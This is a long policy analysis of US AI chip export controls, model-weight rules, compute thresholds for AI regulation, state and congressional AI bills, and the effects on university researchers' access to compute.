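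Universities may also be more cautious than the law requires. Brown University tells its researchers that the advanced-chip rules cover sharing technical information with nationals of arms-embargoed countries, but the 2022 rule exempted deemed exports from its new licence requirement for AI chips. Brown may have been referring to older controls on chip technology, or it may have wanted to keep its warning simple. In September 2024 BIS imposed controls on the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design for the most advanced chips, and Berkeley Lab notes that this rule also excluded some deemed exports. The exclusions show that officials tried to spare laboratories, but each has its own terms, and a small college may have nobody who can interpret them.

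Scientific bodies have defended openness since the Cold War. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the American technology reaching the Soviet Union. In 1985 President Reagan ordered that the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and his order still underlies the exemption for such research. The panel's finding is weaker evidence about China, which sends far more students to American laboratories than the Soviet Union did.

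### Working with a Chinese chip factory

The fundamental-research exemption takes information outside the export regulations, but the October 2022 rule also restricts what Americans may do, whatever information they use. Guidepost Solutions' *“Chipping” Away at the Right to Fundamental Research?* explains that an American may need a licence to support the production of any chip, even a simple one, at a Chinese factory that also makes certain advanced chips. A month after the rule came out, a BIS enforcement official told university lawyers that it applied to universities even when the information was uncontrolled.

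An American professor who helps engineers at such a factory reduce defects in ordinary car chips, for example, could need a licence even if every technique involved had already appeared in a journal. Guidepost, a consultancy, argues that this could undercut free and open fundamental research. This is a stronger legal argument than the complaint about deemed exports, because publishing the work does not remove the restriction. But the restriction applies only to people who help particular factories, not to professors who publish papers for anyone to read. Evidence of abandoned collaborations would show whether the rule has had the effect Guidepost fears.

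### Controls on closed models

In January 2025 BIS tried to control trained models as well as chips, adding an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the control list through the AI Diffusion rule (BIS, 2025). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the entry initially covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

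Sending such weights anywhere abroad would have required a licence or an exception. Companies from the United States and its 18 favoured allies could have used an exception if they kept the weights in secure facilities outside the embargoed countries. Everyone else would have needed a licence, which officials would have refused by default. BIS feared, for example, that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice for making a weapon.

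A researcher in Brazil could still have tested how a closed American model behaves by sending it questions over the internet, but studying its internal workings usually requires the weights. Inside the United States, the rule exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of American and allied companies, so an AI laboratory could have kept its Indian engineers. The exemption would not have covered an Indian doctoral student on a summer placement, so the company might have needed a licence to let the student work with the weights.

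Open-weight models were exempt from the licence requirement regardless of how much compute was used to train them. A company could therefore have published its weights for anyone to download without a licence, but would have needed one to send them privately to a single Polish hospital. This inconsistency mattered less in practice than it might seem, because few companies would give away their most expensive product to avoid applying for a licence.

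The rule also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the threshold "float upwards", and suggests that companies could find it difficult to compare a closed model with an open one.

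Exempting closed models that were weaker than the best published model was sensible, because guarding a model does little good when anyone can download a better one. The exemption would also have narrowed the control considerably by now. The note in the rule does not require the published model to be American, so Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 could have exempted many American closed models. Because companies never had to comply with the weight controls, nobody can measure how much they would have hindered researchers.

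### Should the strongest models be open?

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications policy, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It had examined how much risk open models added beyond closed models and existing technology, and found too little evidence to justify limits. It wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

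Jensen Huang argued in Senate testimony in December 2026 that open models "can help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety and security". His statement gives no examples, and Nvidia benefits when universities and start-ups buy or rent chips to run models themselves. But the argument has merit. With the weights, a researcher can change part of a model and see what happens, or repeat somebody else's experiment on exactly the same model two years later. A company can alter or withdraw a closed model at any time. When the government's order led Anthropic to turn off its leading models in June 2026, anyone working with downloaded weights could have carried on.

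The first argument for limits is that nobody can recall published weights. Users can then try to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. The British tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills suggest that the risks have also grown since 2024, so the 2024 recommendation is a poor guide to what the same agency would conclude today.

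However, an American law could not take Kimi off the internet. If Congress banned open models as capable as Amazon's weaker Ergo, American researchers would probably download the Chinese model instead. The ban would add little security, and American developers would lose their users. A limit makes more sense for an American model that is much more dangerous than anything already public. To set that limit, legislators could borrow the Diffusion rule's comparison with the best published model, but they would have to measure dangerous abilities directly instead of relying on general benchmarks.

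### Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25. Both thresholds apply to the total operations in a training run, whereas TPP measures how many operations a chip can do per second.

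Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data and training methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Hooker cites two models with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms a model with 176 billion. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so a government cannot know whether it has set the threshold at the right level. Hooker found no justification for 10^26 or 10^25 operations in any of the policies that used them.

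Hooker notes that even among models far below either legal threshold, larger ones produce more toxic text and memorise more private data. In mid-2024 no model in use met the American threshold. Officials aimed the rules at dangers they expected from future models, and Hooker wanted them to specify those dangers.

Hooker's examples are less decisive than they look because they compare numbers of parameters, and even a small model can use a lot of compute if it is trained on enough text. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but it didn't necessarily take 22 times as many operations to train. Hooker also ran the research laboratory of Cohere, whose small models, including Aya, benefit from the argument that size matters less than people think. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned Hooker's essay into advice for policymakers.

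Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a threshold that moves each year to cover a certain percentage of new models, combined with an index of several performance measures. This would keep pace with technical progress, but a rule that always covers the top 5%, for example, would include some models even in a year when none is dangerous. Developers also couldn't be sure, when they started training, whether their model would be in the top 5%.

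### The defence by Heim and Koessler

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as a first filter for identifying which models regulators should examine. Under their scheme, a developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the government and test the model. The test results, not the number of operations, would then determine which safeguards the model needed. Heim and Koessler complain that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about the use of compute as a filter and does not describe the existing rules accurately.

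Their case depends on timing, because a developer can estimate compute before training begins but can't test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A cloud provider can also check the compute figure without seeing the model. Hooker's performance index could therefore improve decisions about finished models, but regulators could not use it to identify a dangerous training run in advance. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold exempts developers with little money. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

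This defence weakens if developers can make large improvements after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Take a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations:

2 × 10^25 × 5 = 1 × 10^26
2 × 10^25 × 20 = 4 × 10^26

A fine-tuned model could perform like one at or above the American threshold while using a fifth of the compute. Heim and Koessler still advise regulators to count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute and many companies may fine-tune the same model. The EU counts fine-tuning too. Counting it would make little difference here, because a small amount of compute can bring a large improvement.

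*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists two more gaps. A developer can give a finished model more time to work on each question, which improves its answers without further training, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds make matters worse by giving companies another reason to economise on compute. That incentive is probably weak when companies only have to report, because they already want to save on compute, which for a large model costs far more than the paperwork. It would be stronger if crossing the threshold meant waiting months for a licence.

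### California's two bills

The largest political fight over thresholds concerned SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut down every copy of the model they controlled, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers. Hardly any university could have spent $100 million on a training run, so the bill would have placed almost no direct burden on universities. The indirect risk was more serious, because a company afraid of lawsuits might have stopped publishing the models that universities study.

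Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His objection resembled Hooker's. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models did as much harm.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, which mainly requires transparency. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts fine-tuning towards it. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report on each model at release, report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employee whistleblowers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law has no shutdown requirement. It also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could help university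 researchers if the state funds it.

### Claude models below the line

In December 2026 Anthropic supplied the best test so far of the 10^26 figure. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figures include training after the main run. A commenter there guesses that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

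This is a serious blow to the 10^26 threshold. A filter meant to identify the most advanced models would have missed most of a leading company's releases, just as Hooker predicted. Steady gains in efficiency are enough to cause this. Suppose that developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability. A model that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the executive order in 2023 would take this many three years later:

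10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

That is also below the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler expected thresholds to become outdated in this way and advised regulators to update them, so Anthropic's statement is evidence against the specific number more than against their method. The most capable models may still be the ones that use the most compute, even if all of them use less than lawmakers expected.

A lower threshold would catch more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 and 165 will exceed 10^25. It warns that such numbers could strain regulators and burden a growing group of companies. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude have typically been too high, so forecasts that rely on such estimates may also be too high. For now, the 10^26 threshold looks too lax, which weakens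 the criticism that it overreaches but supports the criticism that it doesn't work.

Regulators could also use a measure other than the number of operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but notes that it doesn't cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss could therefore push companies to shift effort to that stage.

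### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three broader plans to regulate advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, set duties that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties included independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Sorting developers by size avoids part of the problem with Claude, because a large company stays large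 when it trains a model more efficiently, but it could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. As with SB 1047, the effect on researchers would depend largely on what happened to open models. Regulators have more reason to check open weights before release, since a company cannot withdraw them later. But a developer that earns nothing from giving a model away may decide that a long approval process isn't worth the trouble.

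The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and have them test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve, or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". This is the most direct restriction on AI research in any of the three plans. Hashim and colleagues welcome it because it could stop companies from fully automating AI research without human oversight. They mainly object that most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

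Someone worried about overreach would object to the same powers for the opposite reason. A limit on inputs could stop harmless experiments as well as dangerous ones, and the liability rule could deter developers of open models, who cannot monitor what happens to each copy. Both effects would depend on how the final text defines "frontier model" and "unintended action".

State law is another point of dispute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Trahan and Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The stated aim of the July bill was to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state laws. None of the three current plans overrides stronger state laws, so a developer could have to comply with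 both federal and California law.

### Price or regulation?

A more immediate problem for university researchers is a shortage of chips. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in several countries in April 2024. A typical researcher could use one to eight chips for a few days at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, 85% had no budget for renting computing power, and 66% rated their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a chip, and longer before conference deadlines.

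Prices explain much of this. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of a machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, at just under $200,000. Reserving a similar machine from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. They also measured how long it would take to train Pythia-1B, a small language model:

| Equipment | Cost | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Two gaming cards (RTX 3090) | $4,000 | 108 days |
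| Four A100s | $85,000 | 18 days |
| Four H100s | $130,000 | 8 days |

These results are more encouraging than the survey. Pythia's developers used 64 chips for three days, or 192 chip-days. Khandelwal and colleagues used chips more efficiently and needed only four for 18 days, or 72 chip-days. Better software can partly make up for a shortage of money, at least for small models.

Export controls do not stop an American university from buying any of this equipment, and compute thresholds are far out of its reach. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running for a week can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. For a researcher with eight of them, the time needed to reach 10^26 would be:

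10^26 ÷ (8 × 1.9 × 10^20) ≈ 66,000 weeks

That is more than 1,200 years. For American academics, price is a tighter limit than either kind of rule. The controls could still affect the price indirectly, but whether keeping chips from China makes them cheaper for Americans depends on the supply questions that Nvidia and its critics dispute.

The answer may be different abroad. An A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the 4,800 threshold, so a university in a country under the licence requirement cannot simply order one. A respondent in Oman said that "finding GPUs in the Middle East is challenging". BIS had extended its licence requirement to much of the region six months earlier, but the remark does not mention export rules, and high prices or a lack of local dealers could also explain the difficulty. Even the small-order allowance in the withdrawn Diffusion rule, 1,700 H100s a year,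 was many times what the respondents had.

The survey cannot separate the effects of price and regulation because it asked about computing budgets, not licences. The researchers recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so people frustrated by a lack of chips may have been more likely to answer. Even in a random sample of 50, a result of 66% would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from 53% to 79%. Prices and the choice of chips have also changed since April 2024.

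The survey shows how much academics depend on other people's models. Between 70% and 80% used their chips for tasks such as fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones, and 57% analysed models. Only 17% trained even small language or vision models from scratch. A rule that led companies to stop publishing model weights would therefore harm universities much more than a requirement to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

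## How officials and legislators have answered

American universities can teach chip design to foreign students without a licence because officials accepted decades ago that secrecy would damage research. Officials' answers to the newer complaints about AI chips are harder to interpret, because a government may drop a rule because its critics were right, a company lobbied well or a foreign leader wanted something. Officials' changes to the rules are still better evidence of what persuaded them than their statements, since both administrations have claimed to favour security and innovation.

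### Biden's small yard

In September 2022, three weeks before the first AI-chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in chips. It had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. Unlike that aim, which officials could tell they had met, the new one has no obvious stopping point.

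Sullivan answered that worry with a policy he called "a small yard and high fence", which meant strictly controlling only a few technologies with serious military uses. The policy implies that a rule restricting ordinary trade is a mistake. In practice, the range of controlled technologies kept growing. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, gave one reason in December 2023, when she warned companies that if they redesigned a chip to fall below the limit but still run AI, she would control it the next day. That made sense as enforcement, but it also meant companies could not rely on a published limit.

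Raimondo came close to agreeing with the critics on another point. In December 2024 she told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that investment at home mattered more than export controls. Three weeks later her department issued the AI Diffusion rule, the broadest control yet. Biden's officials seem to have accepted that controls alone could not keep America ahead, but not that the controls should therefore be narrower. Their main answer to the complaint about innovation was to subsidise American chip factories and research through the CHIPS Act.

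### Selling the American stack

The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion rule and in July 2025 published its own policy, *America's AI Action Plan*. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser; David Sacks, his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State. They wanted American companies to sell "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software and standards to any country willing to join an American alliance. They argued that if the United States didn't meet these countries' demand, they would turn to its rivals. Microsoft and Oracle had made the same argument against the Diffusion rule a few months earlier.

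But the plan also called for the government to explore location checks on AI chips, control more of the parts used in chipmaking machines, and press allies to adopt matching rules, using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule if they did not. Two of the three chip measures in the 2027 defence bill, on location and on equipment, therefore develop ideas the administration had already endorsed.

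The plan recommended denying advanced compute to adversaries, so selling chips to China needed a separate justification. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave one on television that month, after the government agreed to let H20 sales resume. He said China would get only America's fourth-best chip, but in large enough numbers for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. This was a blunter version of Jensen Huang's argument about keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese officials had found the remark insulting and then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

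The objection about losing foreign markets influenced the Trump administration most. The administration accepted it for friendly countries and, with conditions, for China. But the H200 decision also followed a summit with Xi Jinping and was to bring the government a 25% fee, so it is weak evidence that the argument alone persuaded the administration.

By late 2026 the administration was divided. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cite sources who said Trump had three times approved action to curb Nvidia's chip sales to China while Lutnick stalled. If so, that would help explain why the Treasury and the National Security Council took charge of that month's rule on foreign data centres. Trump's nominee to oversee export controls had taken a firmer line in July, pledging to keep American technology from helping adversaries' armed forces and to work closely with allies and Congress, according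 to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026).

### How three bills reached the defence bill

Members of both parties in Congress were meanwhile trying to limit the administration's discretion. In July 2026, Senate leaders prepared to add three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip sales, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the Chip Security Act on chip tracking.

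The NDAA is attractive because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted its military spending. The final House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also contains a water-projects law, a forestry law and the State Department's authorisation. A legislator who voted against the bill because of one chip provision would be voting against all of those too.

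The chip bills had wide support in committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March. The House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 to 212 in July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributes both results to Democratic opposition to the war in Iran, so the narrow margin is not a sign of doubt about chip controls. Final passage would likewise be weak evidence of how many members support any one of the three measures, and the committee votes are better evidence.

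Industry fought the bills through the autumn. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions. In a letter of 3 September, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the NDAA. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes their warning that even "creating the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology does harm. This objection is hard to satisfy because any tracking bill would give that impression. Among the large AI companies, Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's opposition.

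Beijing objected too. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, accused the United States of "politicising" and "weaponising" trade (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Supporters of the bills can fairly ask why Beijing would complain if controls mainly helped Chinese chipmakers, as critics claim. One possible answer is that Beijing dislikes the immediate damage to its AI companies but still expects its chip industry to gain eventually.

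The White House did not endorse the bills. When Senate Democrats used Xi's visit in September to demand votes on them, White House spokesman Kush Desai said the administration already had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". A year earlier, the White House had backed Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act, so this milder response may have encouraged the sponsors.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed. He had not signalled support before, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the final text, which runs to more than 4,000 pages and contains all three measures. As of 9 December neither chamber had voted on it, though The Business Times reported that Congress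 was on track to pass the controls within days.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Senator Jim Banks's bill would ban companies for at least 18 months from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China or any other country of concern. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the ban would last until at least mid-2028.

For full-strength chips, the ban would change very little. Nvidia's B200, a leading Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of:

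4,500 × 8 = 36,000

BIS offers case-by-case review only below 21,000, so it already presumes denial for the B200. The ban would matter more by taking away the President's freedom to change that policy. In August 2025 Trump said that he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell with 30 to 50% of its performance removed:

36,000 × 0.7 = 25,200
36,000 × 0.5 = 18,000

The slower version would fall below 21,000 and would qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule if its memory were also within the limit. The new ban might or might not cover it, depending on whether officials define the Blackwell class by design or speed.

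Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Congress would get 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. Castro, writing for ITIF about the separate bill in November, describes the method as a joint resolution, which the President can veto. To stop a sale that the President wanted, opponents would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted.

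Congress has long had a similar power over arms sales but has never used it to stop one. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Castro objects that congressional review would create political uncertainty even for sales that meet every existing requirement. Judging by arms sales, Congress would rarely block a licence, and companies would mostly face delay and bad publicity. These would harm them less than the executive branch's sudden policy changes already have.

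Banks and his allies also made a concession to Nvidia in the bill by leaving the H200 under case-by-case review, a policy that many who favour strict controls had opposed. Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped shipping those chips to China, so the legislators gave up little.

### The MATCH Act and the Dutch objection

Critics often complain that when American companies obey a control, foreign companies take the business. The MATCH Act, which Senator Pete Ricketts introduced with Chuck Schumer, Jim Risch and Andy Kim, is based on the same complaint. Under the bill, the Commerce and State departments would ask allied governments to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and those governments would have 150 days to align their rules with American ones. If one refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's companies.

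The companies most affected are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. ASML needs Dutch permission to export its more advanced machines, but China can still buy some that print circuits with deep ultraviolet light, an older method than the one used for the most advanced chips. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. It could lose at most that share, because the bill might not cover the machines that some of its Chinese customers buy.

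The Dutch government, which has an obvious commercial interest, objected on ASML's behalf. It also has a reasonable complaint about sovereignty, because Washington would be overruling a licensing system that the Netherlands tightened at American request. The American trade groups also warned of diplomatic damage in their September letter. Defenders can reply that waiting for agreement puts American companies at a disadvantage. ASML kept selling to Chinese factories for years while American toolmakers faced controls, so a company such as Applied Materials could be better off under the MATCH Act than under rules that bind only Americans.

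Negotiators softened the section on maintenance. Chip factories rely on the makers of their machines for spare parts and repairs, and an earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The compromise would let ASML do so with American permission. Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, said the final version would still bar American technology from exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Dutch therefore got a looser rule for machines already in China, but did not stop the restriction on new sales.

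### Tracking and rented chips

The third measure, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Legislators allowed inventory monitoring in keeping with their earlier concession to companies that called on-chip checks unproven.

Nvidia made a concession of its own shortly before the text came out. On 30 November it announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Nvidia could then hardly argue that foreign customers would never accept monitoring, though it could still argue that a company should choose the method. The requirement also tests the trade groups' fear about foreign trust, since some neoclouds may prefer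 to buy other chips.

Tracking a chip can't reveal who is renting it. Congress wrote the 2018 export-control law mainly for goods and technology that cross a border or change hands, not for rented services. The separate Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreign access through cloud services, so that BIS could require a licence for the use of a chip as well as its sale.

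Castro accepts the purpose but worries that an overly broad law would create uncertainty for legitimate cloud services and add compliance costs. A hospital in São Paulo that rented eight H100s from an American company to analyse scans would be a foreign customer with remote access to a controlled chip, as would a Chinese laboratory renting 8,000. A power to regulate such access would cover both unless Congress or BIS limited it by the amount of compute or the customer's nationality.

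BIS used both kinds of limit in its November 2026 rule, which applies only to "significant" compute and only to customers from China and other embargoed countries. The defence bill goes further in one respect. McGuire says it would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, so a later administration could not simply withdraw the policy. Senator Dave McCormick backed this part of the package. Critics have lost the argument over whether the government should control rented chips at all, but they could still do well in the current dispute over how many customers the controls should affect.

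In *Nvidia*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Stuttaford (2026) calls the government's move against remote use good and overdue, but asks whether Beijing will retaliate. Any retaliation would probably fall on American companies not involved in renting chips, and none of the bills would compensate them.

### The hearing of 3 December

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang at a public hearing titled *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. His relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, was the immediate reason for the hearing.

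In his opening statement, according to the transcript Hendrix published, Scott answered the commercial case against controls by saying that the race for AI "is not simply about market share". He praised the risk-takers who build American companies, but asked whether such companies could handle the most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". His argument goes beyond stopping smugglers and, taken literally, would justify supervising a company that had broken no rule, which is close to what critics mean by overreach.

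Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "spent years boosting the profits of his company" at the country's expense, and asked why the government had let him. The question was more useful for policy than the accusation, since Nvidia needed the administration's permission to sell the H20 and H200. But the committee's only witness could not explain the government's decisions. Senators later voted to subpoena Lutnick if he skipped a hearing on 17 December.

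Warren supports all three bills and summarised the tracking measure by saying that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged". She agrees with Scott and Banks here even though the three senators disagree about much else. Warren also wants to restrain AI development at home, whereas Scott spoke of American companies leading the world. Scott, a Republican, wants Nvidia to flourish, and Warren, a Democrat, distrusts it, but both think sales to China are the wrong way to help it.

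Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his GAIN AI Act, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. If Nvidia has changed its mind, it did so when the new restrictions were already likely to pass and after it had told investors to expect no revenue from China. It would lose little by supporting the restrictions, so its support is poor evidence that it now thinks its old objections were wrong.

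### Targeted enforcement or closed loopholes

Two Washington think tanks with a reputation for supporting business disagree about what should follow. Castro wants targeted enforcement. He accepts that the United States has a legitimate interest in keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military, but thinks an alleged spying operation is a bad reason to pass sweeping restrictions. His main argument is that a law keeping American chips out of China would help Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips even though the companies want Nvidia's.

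Writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China can exploit. A week earlier, AEI's *You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab* had also rejected Lutnick's reasoning, and its point fits Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 well.

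The two positions are less opposed when it comes to smuggling. Prosecutors can already charge a dealer who relabels servers under existing law, and a federal indictment now alleges that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China. But investigators have to find such dealers first, and a tracking requirement would help them do that, so the Chip Security Act would complement targeted enforcement. Castro could reasonably reply that honest owners would bear most of the cost of a system covering every exported chip.

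They disagree more sharply about rented chips. Before November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent advanced chips abroad without a licence, so better enforcement would not have prevented those rentals. AEI has the stronger case here if a few large customers account for most of the risk. If thousands of small customers do, closing the loophole would require the sort of broad supervision of cloud services that Castro fears.

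Both proposals depend on a competent BIS. Raimondo complained in 2023 that the bureau had a budget of about $200 million, which she compared to the price of a few fighter jets. Microsoft opposed the Diffusion rule's caps but also asked for more money for enforcement. With more investigators and licensing officers, the bureau could pursue suspicious buyers sooner, as supporters of controls want, and answer honest exporters faster.

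Licensing delays have been serious. BIS handled 37,943 licence applications in fiscal 2023 and took 38 days on average. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck because of turmoil at the bureau, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Companies that lose a sale while waiting suffer much of the harm of a ban, even though no official has decided that the sale was dangerous. Faster decisions might help these companies more than looser rules would.

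The defence bill would add to the queue. ASML would need permission for repairs, data centres would need licences for some customers, and exporters of advanced chips could have to wait for Congress. If the 30-day review came after an ordinary licence decision, an average case would take:

38 + 30 = 68 days

The average is only a rough guide, since it covers all kinds of goods and AI chips probably take longer. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Chip Security Act would cost $12 million over about six years, or $2 million a year, which is 1% of the budget Raimondo described. The NDAA cannot pay for any of this by itself, because it authorises spending and a separate appropriations law has to provide the money. If Congress adds the duties without the staff, exporters will have a better argument against the system's delays than they had against the old rules.

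### Which objections changed policy

The table lists what officials and legislators did about the main objections up to 9 December 2026. The defence-bill measures were not yet law.

| Objection | Response | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on friendly countries drive away customers | Accepted | Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion rule, though BIS later added licence requirements for five countries |
| A ban on sales gives the Chinese market to Huawei | Compromise | Conditional H200 sales from January 2026; the OVERWATCH Act would ban Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months |
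| Priority for American buyers is unnecessary | Accepted by Congress, then rejected by BIS | GAIN AI Act dropped in 2025; American priority written into the H200 conditions |
| On-chip location checks are unproven | Compromise | Chip Security Act, which would allow inventory monitoring instead |
| Foreign toolmakers take the sales that Americans lose | Accepted, by extending controls to allies | MATCH Act |
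| Pressure on allies damages relations | Compromise | MATCH Act's 150-day period and licences for servicing |
| Rules on rented chips will burden ordinary customers | Compromise | November 2026 rule, limited to "significant" compute for customers from embargoed countries |
| Review by Congress makes sales unpredictable | Rejected | OVERWATCH Act's 30-day review |
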